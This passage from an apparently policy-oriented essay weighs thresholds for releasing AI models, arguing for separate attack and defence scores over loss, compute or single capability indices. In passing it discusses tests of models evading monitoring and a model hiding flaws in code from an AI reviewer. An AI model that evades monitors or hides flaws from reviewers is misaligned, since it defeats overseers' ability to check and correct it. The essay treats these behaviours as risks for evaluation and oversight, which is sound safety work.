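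Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove much of this problem, as long as no developer had trained on that text. Loss would still not measure attack skill, because two models with the same loss could differ by role, with one scoring like X and the other like Y. For example, removing attack material from training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, might weaken a model as an attacker while barely changing how well it predicts ordinary code.

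Training compute has a similar weakness. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that different kinds of training turn compute into ability at different rates. Anthropic says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. Loss is probably the better general measure, because it reflects improvements in training methods that a count of operations doesn't reflect.

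Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than it first appears. Pachocki proposed limits based on loss and other measurements, and Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning. Kaplan would add the capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that the share of development work done by AI and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

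Kaplan's index would not by itself solve the problem of models ranking differently in different roles. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that it uses item response theory to give each model one ability score on the same scale as the tests. This is much like an Elo rating with a test as the opponent, and it can hide differences between roles in the same way. The tests of evading monitoring come closest to a threshold for one role.

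### When defence should count

A threshold for attack measures what a model could do to an undefended or fixed target. Judging the net risk of releasing the model also requires estimating how much it would help defenders. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) compares AI with the internet, where software, standards, monitoring and emergency response teams reduced the risk to a level society could live with. Altman and Brockman also count better cyber defence among AI's benefits.

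The attack–defence model shows when that benefit outweighs the harm. Suppose attacks on a certain kind of company succeed 20% of the time. A new AI model then adds 1 unit of log-odds to attackers' skill and 1.5 to the skill of any defender that uses it, and every attacker adopts it at once.

| Target | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Any company before the release | 20% |
| Company that uses the new model | 13% |
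| Company that does not | 40% |

Even though the model helps defence more than attack, three-quarters of the companies would have to use it before the overall success rate of attacks fell back to 20%. Even then, the number of successful attacks could rise if the model made attacks cheaper and therefore more frequent. A strong defence score is therefore a poor reason to relax safeguards on the day of release, but a better one to give defenders access first, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

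Self-play is useful here, even though it cannot rank models in either role. When both sides use the same model, the result depends on a − d + r, which is the balance a company would face after everyone had adopted that model. The test is informative only if its rules roughly match the advantages attackers and defenders have in reality, including how quickly defenders can install a fix.

When a company relies on one model to review another's work, the threshold has to be a minimum defence score. If that minimum is 50, Y qualifies and X does not. If the minimum applied to the average score instead, X would pass, because its average is 55. A company that uses averages can therefore miss a dangerous attacker as well as approve a poor reviewer.

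The minimum also has to rise as the models under review improve. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the flaws that one model hides in its code. If another model is 1 unit of log-odds better at hiding flaws, the same reviewer would catch only 60% of them. A fixed defence score could then give false reassurance.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already separates oversight from ability. It proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee AI agents and intervene in their actions, and how the company allocates its computing power. A company could meet a target on the first measure and fail on the second, and a combined score would hide that failure.

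### Objections to testing each role

Each role may need its own threshold even if general ability explains most of the differences between models. The correlations between opposing roles come from groups that include very weak models, but threshold decisions often concern models of similar ability.

If a general factor accounts for 71% of the variance in each role and the rest is specific to that role, the correlation between roles is 0.71. Among models whose general ability has half the standard deviation, the general variance falls from 0.71 to about 0.18, while the specific variance stays at 0.29. The correlation then falls to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.29), or 0.38. General ability therefore predicts attack skill less well when the models being compared are closer in general ability.

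The argument for using general ability as a stand-in is stronger when models are tracked over time. A model family that keeps improving will eventually cross any limit, so the stand-in may catch it only a little late. Anthropic's internal models rose from 175.8 on the company's index in August 2026 to 186.3 in November. At that pace, the 12-point gap between o3 and GPT-4.5 equals three to four months of progress, which is still long enough for a company to release a model without the safeguards it needs.

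Another objection is that a low score may reflect poor elicitation, meaning the evaluator failed to bring out what the model can do. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, notes that commitments triggered by capability levels rely on accurate evaluations. The post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* raised the concern about poor elicitation in outside testing of that 2024 model. Testers who cannot switch off a model's refusals may miss dangerous abilities that users later find with far more time and better methods.

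Scores depend on the harness, so the two roles need separate scores, measured in different ways. For a limit on attack, the evaluator should use the best result from several harnesses, with refusals suppressed where possible, because an attacker can choose the harness. A low attack score may therefore understate what the model can do. A reviewer should be scored in the harness the company will use, and a low defence score there is enough to disqualify it.

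The most practical objection is that testing more roles takes more resources. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without access to a model. Such experiments require people, time and secure facilities, and adding a role means designing and running new tasks. But a company does not need to test every role for every decision. To find out whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, it needs the attack score. It needs a defence score only if it plans to rely on the model for defence or count that ability as a benefit of release.

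### Choosing between the rules

Separate limits fit these decisions best because each can have its own level and direction. If the maximum attack score is 60 and the minimum defence score for reviewers is 50, X needs stronger safeguards and cannot be a reviewer, while Y can be a reviewer without stronger safeguards. The evaluator doesn't have to decide how many points of defence make up for a point of attack.

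A limit on the highest score is simpler and catches every model that exceeds it in either role. It makes sense if high ability in any role calls for the same safeguards. However, it needs a scale on which 60 means the same level of concern in both roles, and game results cannot provide one because they do not establish the level of attack skill relative to defence skill. In the population modelled above, it would also impose safeguards on 23% of models, although only 16% are strong attackers.

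One limit with a safety margin is cheapest if a company already has a combined score. The necessary margin follows from

attack = average + (attack − defence) / 2

If no model's attack score exceeds its defence score by more than 30 points, an average limit of 45 catches every model with an attack score above 60. The limit catches X, which averages 55, but it also catches Y. A model with a wider gap between its scores can fall below the limit. For example, a model with 80 in attack and 5 in defence averages 42.5, so the rule would miss it even though it is the strongest attacker of the three.

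The safety margin has to cover the gap between general ability and attack skill, which statistical error bars do not measure. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a method that gives Epoch's index better-justified uncertainty estimates. Those estimates show how precisely the tests measure general ability. More tests of general ability would reduce that uncertainty without narrowing the gap.

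A general measure can still save money as a first screen. In the modelled population, screening by average score with a cut-off of 0.53 would select 28% of models for a full attack test and miss 5% of the strong attackers. Loss could serve as a similar screen during training, before there is a finished model to test, provided that the model still gets an attack test after reinforcement learning, even if its loss suggested low risk.
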